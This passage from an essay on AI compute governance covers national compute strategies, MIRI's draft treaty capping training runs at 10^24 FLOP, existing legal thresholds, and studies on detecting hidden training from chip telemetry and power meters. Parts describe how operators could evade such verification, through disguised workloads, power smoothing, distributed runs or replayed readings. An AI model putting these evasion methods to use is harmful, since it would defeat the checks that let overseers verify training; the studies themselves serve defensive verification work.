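| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 235,000 (rough estimate) | 7×10^26 | 1.5 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 | 5×10^27 | 9 |

War has made the plan less certain. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target. In September, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the government was replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, some underground. The first phase is going ahead, but its progress is unclear.

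Spreading out the chips makes them harder to destroy but less useful for a single large training run. It would also complicate inspection, because inspectors would have more sites to visit and analysts might struggle to estimate the size of an underground hall from satellite images. The hall would still have to release its heat somewhere, though.

### Build, pool, align or rely

Governments have four broad options, and many combine several. The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of aligning with one power. Its ambassador to Washington said in May, "We are not hedging," according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In return for that commitment and a promise of very large investments in the United States, the country gets frontier-scale hardware sooner than Europe. It also accepts American suppliers, operators and export conditions.

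The argument for building at home is partly about bargaining power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates that the continent has about 5% of world AI compute and forecasts much the same share in 2031. It recommends aiming for 15%, because foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a continent with that much compute. Given its forecast of about 370 gigawatts worldwide, 15% would be about 56 gigawatts, while Europe will have about 2 by the end of 2026. Bargaining power also depends on who owns and uses the sites, since a data centre like Sines adds to Europe's total but serves an American company.

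Giving up on training is much cheaper. A country can pay to use foreign models over the internet, or it can download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and run it on its own machines. The risk of paying for foreign access became clear in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

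Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded, but it may be weaker than the leading models. In tests by British and American government evaluators, the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The evaluators had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap. Abecassis and colleagues say that governments may stop developers from publishing the weights of more dangerous models, in which case countries relying on open-weight models would fall further behind. Woodward and Rogoyski share that worry but still recommend open-weight models, combined with negotiated guarantees of access, domestic inference and pooled regional projects. They consider training at the leaders' pace out of reach for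 nearly every state.

| Course | Supporters or examples | Cost | Dependence on American chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at home | Switzerland, South Korea; Europe 2031 for the continent | About $12 million of chip time for a run like Apertus; billions for a frontier cluster | High for new chips; installed ones keep working |
| Pool with others | Abecassis and colleagues; in part, the EU | About $2 billion per member for one 2028 cluster shared by ten | High, and concentrated at a few sites |
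| Align with one power | United Arab Emirates | Over $30 billion for the campus, partly from foreign partners | Complete |
| Rely on others' models | Most national model projects, usually with open weights | Low at first, then rising with use | Through the provider, or through the chips for running open models |

All four courses depend on the United States, but a cut-off would affect some sooner than others. A US government order can end access to a closed model within days. If the United States stopped selling chips, a country with its own cluster could keep training for years on its existing, aging hardware. This seems to me the best argument for a modest national cluster, even one that will never approach the frontier.

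### What governments have chosen

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covers 185 government-backed projects, of which 59% are for infrastructure, 32% for models and 9% for data. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, and the ten biggest spenders for about 90%. These totals combine money already spent with money governments have only said they intend to spend, so a few large announcements can dominate them. At the small end of the range, a shared cluster in Cape Town for African universities has an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million.

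Few of these projects do much to reduce reliance on American technology. More than three-fifths have disclosed a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have at least one American partner. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April, though some of these projects may not have named their suppliers. CNAS concludes that a national data centre only shifts dependence from American cloud companies to American chipmakers. That is true, but it leaves out how much longer a country can keep computing after American companies cut it off if it already has the chips than if it rents them through the cloud.

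Most countries with a model project adapt an open-weight model instead of training their own. Of the 25 projects that name the model they started from, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta. But training from scratch is becoming more common. There were 21 such projects by June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

One of these is A.X K1, which a consortium led by SK Telecom trained under a South Korean government programme in about 73 days, using between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200s. It has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each token, and the rule of thumb includes only those 33 billion. One pass through its 10 trillion training tokens would therefore take about 2×10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train Apertus. Both models fall near the middle of the intermediate band, and both needed at most a few thousand chips.

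## A draft treaty that would monitor runs far below the frontier

The most detailed proposal for an international agreement on AI training would have prohibited both the Swiss and the South Korean run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. MIRI holds that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task, would most likely cause human extinction if companies built it with present methods. The treaty would stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not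 exist yet.

### Two lines and a sixteen-chip limit

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval and inspectors would monitor the training. Developers would not have to report runs below 10^22 FLOP. People could keep using existing models of any size but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Developers have already published the weights of many such models, and nobody can withdraw them.

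The draft's upper threshold is about a seventh of the compute used to train Apertus, a twentieth of GPT-4's and a five-hundredth of Grok 4's. A run of that size costs around a million dollars. The draft counts operations either in the number format used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the total by choosing a different format.

Under a third limit, any group of chips with more arithmetic speed or more memory than 16 H100s must be in a registered facility. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, work on the same job, or are in machines linked at more than 25 gigabits per second. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. The American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies, about 758 H100s, is 47 times as high.

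Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips to fit the two FLOP thresholds. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation (two and a half times the speed assumed in the earlier tables), 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. The limit fits less well with the rule on existing models, because somebody with a legal, unregistered cluster could break that rule by performing 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days.

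### Registering chips and inspecting sites

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters above the limit and give the treaty's technical body a register of them. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers and how they are connected, and would be updated every 90 days. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a registered site.

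Large data centres could mostly stay where they are. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move them into shared facilities and use them remotely.

Under the schedule in an appendix, authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest could take two years, which seems inconsistent with the treaty's 120-day deadline. Satellites can detect the largest sites, but authorities would depend on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers to find small ones. Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that monitoring at 16 H100s is probably unreliable.

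Before a run between the two thresholds, the developer would give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data, plus an estimate of the FLOP the run would use. An American and a Chinese inspector would each have to be physically present and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only training methods from an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model's abilities looked worrying.

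Registered sites would also have to accept continuous checks on what their chips were doing, using methods such as cameras, power and network measurements, and rerunning samples of recorded work. If inspectors could not confirm that the chips were complying, the operator would have to switch them off.

Any member could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. However, the treaty's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own verification through their intelligence services. For a country that remained suspicious, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists sanctions and, in the extreme, targeted cyber or military action against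 facilities developing superintelligence.

### Why the lines are so low

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers only learn a model's capabilities after training, when it may be too late. They can calculate training compute in advance. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would require, so MIRI recommends a wide margin. It describes the upper threshold as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP would not be enough for superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty takes effect.

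The margin also allows for a delay before the treaty takes effect, which MIRI imagined happening one or two years after publication. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years would match one of 9×10^24 FLOP today. MIRI thinks the recent trend is even faster.

Scher and colleagues point to a precedent for setting limits below what countries already have. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

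Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models supports putting a safety limit well below the largest runs. It is much weaker evidence for setting that limit at 10^24, since Anthropic did not say how far below 10^26 those models were.

### Thresholds in law

Legislators have chosen higher lines, and crossing them brings duties rather than a ban.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What happens above it | Status |
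|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Developer must document the model | Duties began in August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 | Developer must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025; enforcement scheduled from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |
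| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Developer had to report to the federal government | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| Draft treaty | 10^22 and 10^24 | Monitoring above the first, prohibition above the second | Proposal only |

The AI Act itself contains Europe's 10^25 line, while the 10^23 line comes from the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the 10^23 line as an "indicative criterion", so a larger model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, and a smaller one with broad abilities may. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft had put this line at 10^22, where the treaty's monitoring would begin. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above even the 10^23 line and 126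 more that might be.

According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, and developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A reader of MIRI's post on the thresholds noted that California's 10^26 figure includes fine-tuning, and that the treaty's numbers are far below anything regulators treat as frontier. The gap between the hardware limits is even larger, because the rescinded American order also required companies to report clusters above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s, which is over 6,000 times the treaty's limit.

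Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the 10^25 threshold to 10^26 in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they expected the existing threshold to cover too many older ones. A threshold meant for that has to rise as the largest runs grow, whereas the treaty's threshold has to fall over time if training methods keep improving, because it is meant to keep every new model below a dangerous level of ability.

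The advice to use a threshold of 10^26 operations is now outdated, because it would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, assuming regulators count compute as Anthropic does. California has this problem now. The EU is less exposed to it, because the Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities.

Compute can still be useful as a first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a separate paper with the same main title, called it the most suitable measure available for finding models that deserve scrutiny. But the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that specialists were divided on the role compute thresholds should play.

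### Checking a declared amount of compute

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask each developer for two estimates of a training run's compute, one based on the chips and training time and the other on the model's parameters and training tokens. The two estimates usually agree to within a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. A tenfold gap would be evidence of false reporting. Regulators could make a third estimate from the electricity used.

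The rule of thumb applied earlier to Apertus is accurate enough for the second estimate. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, it gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06×10^25 from a detailed count.

A developer could still pass by falsely halving both the tokens and the chip-hours in its report, since the two estimates would agree but both be wrong. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a developer's own figures cannot expose fraud, and that direct verification requires access to the hardware. A cloud company could supply independent records of how many chips a customer had and for how long, which would put an upper limit on the size of the run. But a developer could split a run among several cloud companies, and some developers own their cloud. About three-quarters of data centres are also outside Europe, where EU regulators have little power to demand records.

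A twofold error in measuring compute is tolerable when crossing the threshold only triggers paperwork, but less so when the threshold separates legal runs from banned ones. A run declared at 8×10^23 FLOP might have used 1.6×10^24. But the treaty's inspectors would have an easier task than European regulators because they would see the code, the data and the chips.

Regulators must also decide which computation to count. Erben and colleagues would include whatever directly updates the final model's parameters and exclude abandoned experiments. They would also exclude the generation of synthetic training data, although the AI Act's preamble lists it among the activities that improve a model. By default, they would count 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26 for a model made by combining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each. They admit that developers could exploit this to hide compute, but have seen no sign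 of it so far.

Complete logs for every chip would be unwieldy in a large cluster, because with 100,000 chips some piece of hardware fails about every half hour. Erben and colleagues propose accepting averages for the whole cluster instead. Averages would be enough to estimate the size of a declared run, but they could easily hide a few hundred chips doing something else.

### Runs that nobody declares

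To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers, keeping a map of large clusters, protecting whistleblowers, and estimating compute from a model's test scores. Each method has gaps. Customer checks miss developers who own their chips, and a map shows where a run could happen but not whether it did. Estimates from test scores require a model to test, and they would make an honest developer with unusually efficient methods look suspicious. Erben and colleagues conclude that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements.

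*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a stricter approach called compute accounting. A data centre records everything its chips do, and the verifier checks the records, partly by rerunning some of the work. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

The lower the compute threshold, the more complete these accounts must be. On the draft treaty's assumptions (8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation), about 390 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in a month, which is one chip in nearly 4,000 at a site the size of Colossus 2. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 39,000 chips over the same period, or one in 40. A low threshold would therefore require far more precise monitoring of the largest data centres, as well as monitoring of small ones.

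A cheater could also spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that better methods of distributed training will let clusters of around 5,000 chips combine for a large run, so verifiers may have to monitor fairly small data centres even if the threshold is high. They estimate that most of the verification methods they review need years of development.

### Which countries each line would affect

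Under the assumptions used earlier (90 days at 40% utilisation and $35,000 per chip), the number of affected countries grows quickly as the monitoring threshold falls.

| Line (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Approximate hardware cost | Countries with one large enough site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | $1.1 billion | At least 3: United States, China, Portugal |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | $110 million | At least 5: the same three, Germany, Switzerland |
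| 10^24 | 320 | $11 million | At least the same 5, probably many more |
| 10^23 | 32 | $1 million | Probably at least 32 |
| 10^22 | 3 | $110,000 | Nearly all |

With a threshold of 10^26, the United States and China could settle most of the details between themselves and then bring in a few countries that host large sites. With a threshold of 10^22, inspectors would need access to almost every country with a research university. The hardware limit applies even more widely because it doesn't depend on what the chips are used for, so a hospital with 24 H100s would have to register them even if it had never trained a model.

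The EU's thresholds, by contrast, apply to models on the European market. An American developer that offers a model there has to comply even if all its chips are in the United States, but the rules don't cover a country that trains a model purely for its own use outside Europe.

The treaty would also narrow the gap between countries. Alps could complete the largest permitted run in under three days, so a million more chips would give an American developer little advantage in training new models. But American and Chinese companies would keep their existing models, and the two governments would control everyone else's training. Swiss researchers would need both an American and a Chinese inspector to sign off before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP in Lugano. In return, members could buy and use AI chips, which the treaty would generally deny to countries that stayed out.

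### Algorithms, inference and small laboratories

Better algorithms are the most serious threat to a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, what takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers would not have to report a run of that size. Scher and colleagues would therefore have the treaty also restrict research on more efficient general-purpose training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. They think this is enforceable partly because few researchers are involved, perhaps 5,000 at the leading companies, and governments could interview and monitor them.

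That might work against a large secret programme. It would be much less reliable against a small group developing a new method on ordinary computers, a difficulty Scher and colleagues acknowledge. One reader of MIRI's post argued that if 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, were enough for superintelligence, no limit could be enforced, so governments should make plans that don't depend on enforcing one. MIRI's approach puts safety ahead of ease of monitoring and depends heavily on the research ban holding.

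Heavy use of inference causes a different problem. Some models give better answers when they compute for longer before replying, so training compute alone no longer determines what they can do. Erben and colleagues consider this outside the scope of a threshold for developers, except where a developer uses such techniques during training. Scher and colleagues argue that controlling training would be enough if the treaty came soon. As of August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for running them to bring superintelligence much closer. Once models could do that, inspectors would have to control how people used them, which would be far more intrusive. This argument gets weaker over time, because the treaty would leave the newest models in use, and models have improved greatly since August 2025.

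The treaty would also burden universities and small companies. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues reply that few individuals own that many, and that owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. They add that governments could offer compensation or cheap electricity. The technical body could also exempt work such as medical AI or self-driving cars from the training limits.

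These answers deal fairly well with the hardware. A laboratory that already rents its chips would notice little difference. The research restrictions would be much harder on universities, because the treaty forbids members from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. A computer science department could keep working on drug discovery or weather models, but might have to stop teaching students how to train general-purpose models more efficiently.

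## Telling training from inference by chip readings and power meters

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict new training but let people keep using existing models. The same chips can do both, so an inspector has to find out which one a chip is doing, preferably without seeing the operator's code or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) noted that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Three teams have since published error rates. Two measured real chips, at most eight at a time, and the third simulated a whole data centre.

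### Why training leaves a trace

A model needs only a forward pass to answer a user, in which the chips run tokens through its parameters to get a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and an update that applies the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much as running the finished model on it. This is why the rule of thumb applied to Apertus counts six FLOP per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass.

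When many chips train one model, each chip processes its own share of the data, then exchanges results with the others. None can start the next step until the exchange is complete. Chips use more power while calculating than while communicating, so the power of the whole cluster rises and falls about once a second. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built a model of this cycle from published measurements. In their model, calculation fills 55–80% of each cycle, and power then drops by about 30%. But *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, reports that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second.

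Inference has no such common rhythm, because requests join and leave each server's queue all the time and separate servers don't wait for one another. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) therefore expects smaller fluctuations from inference, but notes a lack of real-world data on how data centres' power demand fluctuates.

### Readings from the chips themselves

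*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves: power, temperature, memory in use, how busy the processor and memory are, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. Software can collect these readings once a second without slowing the chip, and they contain no direct information about the model or its training data.

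The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200, with at most eight chips working together. Of these, 867 were training runs (almost half of them disguised), 352 were inference runs, and 185 were other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers used the recordings to fit a random forest, a program in which hundreds of decision trees vote on whether a recording shows training.

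The program was right 98.2% of the time, and five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty. It detected only 43–87% of the training when the operator used the hardest kinds of disguise and the program had not seen them before.

The program also mistook about 3% of other work for training. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips at any moment. An inspector could require many chips to be flagged at once, but that helps only if the errors are independent. If the program mistakes an unusual inference workload for training on one chip, it would probably do so on every chip running that workload.

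### A probe on one chip's power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded changes in the current ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings cover 17 open-weight language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

A random forest classified the recordings as training, inference or other work with 97% accuracy, even for models excluded from its fitting data. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, when the chip mostly waits for memory and its power draw briefly dips. Keeping only one in every 256 samples made little difference, so a slower and presumably cheaper instrument might be enough. The hardest unfamiliar method of disguising training reduced detection to 48–88%, but an additional check raised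 it to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe on the same model of chip but tested whether the chip was doing what its operator had declared. Kimpson recorded the declared work, then fitted a program to flag anything that looked different. In 23.4 hours of recordings, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, although it had not been fitted to any examples of cheating. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

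An alarm shows only that work is undeclared, not that it is training. Ordinary non-AI calculations triggered the alarm almost continuously. All the AI work in the test came from one small model with 168 million parameters, and the simulated cheater did not adapt to the detector. A commercial site serves many models under changing loads, and inspectors would need recordings of every kind of declared work.

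### A slow meter on a whole facility

A probe on every chip would be hard to install in a large data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore tested whether a single meter on a facility's power supply could detect the one-second rhythm of a large training run.

They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated the power use. For training they used Ko and Zhu's model, and for inference they built their own, which they have not checked against real measurements. In each five-minute recording, the main job could use up to 90% of the facility's peak AI power. Eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had to decide whether the main job was training or inference.

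Detecting training by its rhythm is difficult because the rhythm varies. Each step finishes only when the slowest chip does, so an overheating processor or a congested cable slows the whole run, sometimes for hours. A test for a constant rhythm detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when its frequency typically varied by 0.4 cycles per second.

Kimpson and colleagues instead borrowed a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research:

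1. Cut the five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The "contrast" of a frequency is the logarithm of its strength divided by the frame's median strength.
3. Choose one frequency in each frame to form the path with the highest score:

**score = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ 36**

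A frequency step is one-sixteenth of a cycle per second. A real rhythm produces high contrast at nearly the same frequency from one frame to the next, so a path can follow it with few penalties. Random fluctuations are strong at one frequency in one frame and at another in the next, so a path must either incur penalties for large jumps or accept low contrast. The detector reports training if the score exceeds about 0.91, a threshold that only 1% of the simulated recordings without a main training run exceed.

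This tracker found every run whose rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% of runs at the most extreme wandering tested. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The most effective way found to hide training escaped a full day of monitoring in 13% of simulated runs, but in a small real-world test it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

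A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording would give about three false alarms a day per meter. Combining the evidence from a whole day reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run. The rate could be higher in real facilities, because other equipment can draw power in a similar rhythm to training. In simulations of five non-training loads that resembled training, including regular bursts of inference, the classifiers labelled at least 97% of the recordings as training.

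### Larger clusters and small runs inside them

A single chip is a poor guide to the rhythm of a large cluster. On one A100, an older Nvidia chip, the rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4%, because a lone chip never has to wait for others. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and reports that when most of a cluster trains one model, the chips' power swings add up to large swings for the whole data centre. The rhythm therefore exists at a very large site, but nobody has published a detection rate for a site of that size.

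In theory, a larger cluster should make the rhythm clearer. The combined swings of synchronised chips grow in proportion to the number of chips, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. Going from 16 chips to 160,000 would make the rhythm 10,000 times as large and the unrelated fluctuations 100 times as large, so the ratio of rhythm to fluctuations would be 100 times as high.

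That applies when the whole site trains one model. If the run stays the same size while the site around it grows to 100 times its size, the unrelated fluctuations grow tenfold and the run becomes harder to find.

The fast signals that Gargiulo and Kulp measured may also be hard to use at larger sites. Ardestani and colleagues found that chips in the same training run reach their peak power a few milliseconds apart. These gaps hardly affect a one-second rhythm, but they would probably blur faster signals if one probe covered many chips. A site like Meta's might then need 83,000 probes.

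Inspectors could deal with dilution by placing slow meters closer to the chips. Meta's site, which has five buildings and 60 main switchboards feeding smaller power panels, shows how many meters they might need. By Meta's estimate, each GB200 there is equivalent to about 2.4 H100s, so the site has roughly 200,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The table compares this with the number of H100s that could perform 10^24 FLOP (390) or 10^26 FLOP (39,000) in a month on the draft treaty's assumptions.

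| Position of meter | Meters needed | H100e behind each | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site | 1 | 200,000 | 0.2% of the load | 20% of the load |
| Building | 5 | 40,000 | 1% of one building | Nearly all of one building |
| Main switchboard | 60 | 3,300 | 12% of one switchboard | 12 switchboards |
| Power panel | About 580 | 350 | Slightly more than one panel | About 110 panels |

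These figures are rough, and they assume that each run uses neighbouring chips and that a panel feeds four racks of 36 chips. In the facility simulation, the tracker detected every main run even when the run drew only 20% of the power. However, the rest went to other training and fine-tuning jobs, whose own rhythms may have helped. In a separate simulation, other classifiers detected every run that made up half the load. A single site meter might therefore detect a run of 10^26 FLOP at Meta's site. Detecting a run of 10^24 FLOP would probably require meters on the panels, and Colossus 2 would need more than 4,000 of them at the same density.

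Existing meters may be too slow for this. Readings from Meta's racks are one-second averages, recorded only every few seconds. In the simulation, one-second averaging alone reduced detection to 32%.

### Smoothing and looser synchronisation

Data centres also have good reasons to smooth out the rhythmic power swings of training. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes ever-larger swings in training jobs that use tens of thousands of chips. These swings can damage equipment and destabilise the electricity grid. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites grid reliability guidance that suggests limiting oscillations as a condition of connecting a data centre. Grid regulators could therefore require operators to remove the signal that inspectors need.

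Power smoothing is already in use. Ardestani and colleagues tested software that gives Meta's chips extra work during pauses. It removed the visible training pulses from the site's power draw and reduced performance by less than 3%. They did not look for faint rhythms, which a sensitive detector might still have found. NVIDIA has built smoothing into its GB200 generation, including limits on how quickly power can change and a minimum power level.

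In the facility simulation, equipment that removed half the power swing near the rhythm's frequency lowered the tracker's detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90% or more near the middle of the frequency range the tracker searched reduced detection to 45–63%. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate a battery large enough to flatten the load completely. For that case, they suggest placing a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, because it would have to charge and discharge in time with the training run.

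Moving the meter would not help if the smoothing happens inside the chips, because the power draw is already steady at the cable. A fast probe might tell the extra work from real inference, but none of these studies tested that.

The tracker also doesn't cover less synchronised training, because it is designed for runs in which all chips finish a step together, every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. In a simulated run with much looser timing, the researchers' other classifiers detected 47% to 100% of the recordings, depending on the classifier.

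Reinforcement learning may be difficult to recognize as training for a different reason. The model's attempts at tasks are inference, so a run could look like inference much of the time. None of the three studies lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training workloads.

Splitting a training run across several sites does not necessarily hide the rhythm if the sites stay synchronised. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that all campuses working on the same run would show the same cycle at nearly the same time. An inspector with meters at each campus could compare the recordings and discover that apparently separate jobs were part of one run.

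### New chips and unfamiliar work

To test their program on unfamiliar chips, Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight types of chip and tried it on a ninth, repeating this for each type. Its accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99.4% every time. Programs fitted to only one consumer chip were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. Varied examples therefore seem to matter a great deal, and researchers plan to gather more labelled readings on public clusters.

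These experiments used only Nvidia chips. Google uses mostly its own TPUs, and Horinger runs on Huawei chips, so inspectors would need new recordings from those chips before they could trust a classifier on them. The rhythm in power draw at a facility meter should depend less on the manufacturer, since it comes from chips waiting for each other, but that is also untested.

Classifiers can mislabel unfamiliar work even on a familiar chip. Kimpson took two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp and tested them on new recordings from the same model of chip. The first labelled every recording of prompt processing, a normal part of inference, as training. The second made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Differences in the measuring equipment may explain some of these errors, but an inspector installing a classifier at a new site would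 face such differences too.

Kimpson's own method is also sensitive to when its reference is recorded. When the reference was recorded in a few minutes on one day, the method flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. Recording the reference on several days largely solved this for inference, at least over the five days of the experiment.

### Who can vouch for the readings

Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the readings are genuine. This is a reasonable assumption when a cloud company monitors a customer, because the customer controls only its own programs and the company controls the machine. Cloud companies could start using the method without new hardware.

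An inspector monitoring the cloud company is in a weaker position, because the company controls the software that reads the chips and could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Even an accurate classifier would then be given false data. Rahman and Tajdari checked the chips' power readings against an external plug-in meter, but only for 49 workloads on one desktop computer.

They argue that an inspector would need three protections to trust a chip's own readings. The operator must be unable to alter the readings at their source, the chip must sign them so that nobody can replace them in transit, and the inspector must be able to confirm that the monitoring software is unmodified. Ansari points out that manufacturers designed the existing counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari also cites an estimate that full on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four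 years to develop, and four more years to become widespread enough.

An external probe avoids the operator's software, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would need physical access to the hardware, protection for the probe and probably a continuous presence on site. Kimpson found that if the reference recording of declared work includes training, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and then test the monitor with work they know to be training.

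### From the type of work to the amount

Detecting training is enough only if all training is banned. Most proposed rules allow training up to a limit, so an inspector also has to estimate how much computation was done. An energy meter seems suited to this because every operation uses energy.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. In simplified form:

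**maximum hidden operations = (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation**

Hidden work must also fit into the time declared work leaves free. The uncertainty is large because the energy per operation depends on the number format and on the numbers being multiplied. On A100s, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold overall and twofold within a single 16-bit format.

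In the worst case, the declared work needs 42% of the chip's time, and the meter reading cannot rule out that the chip spent the other 58% on hidden 8-bit operations. The reading then gives the inspector no information beyond the fact that the chip had spare time. Because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the hidden work could amount to 1.16 times everything the chip could have done in 16-bit arithmetic over the whole period.

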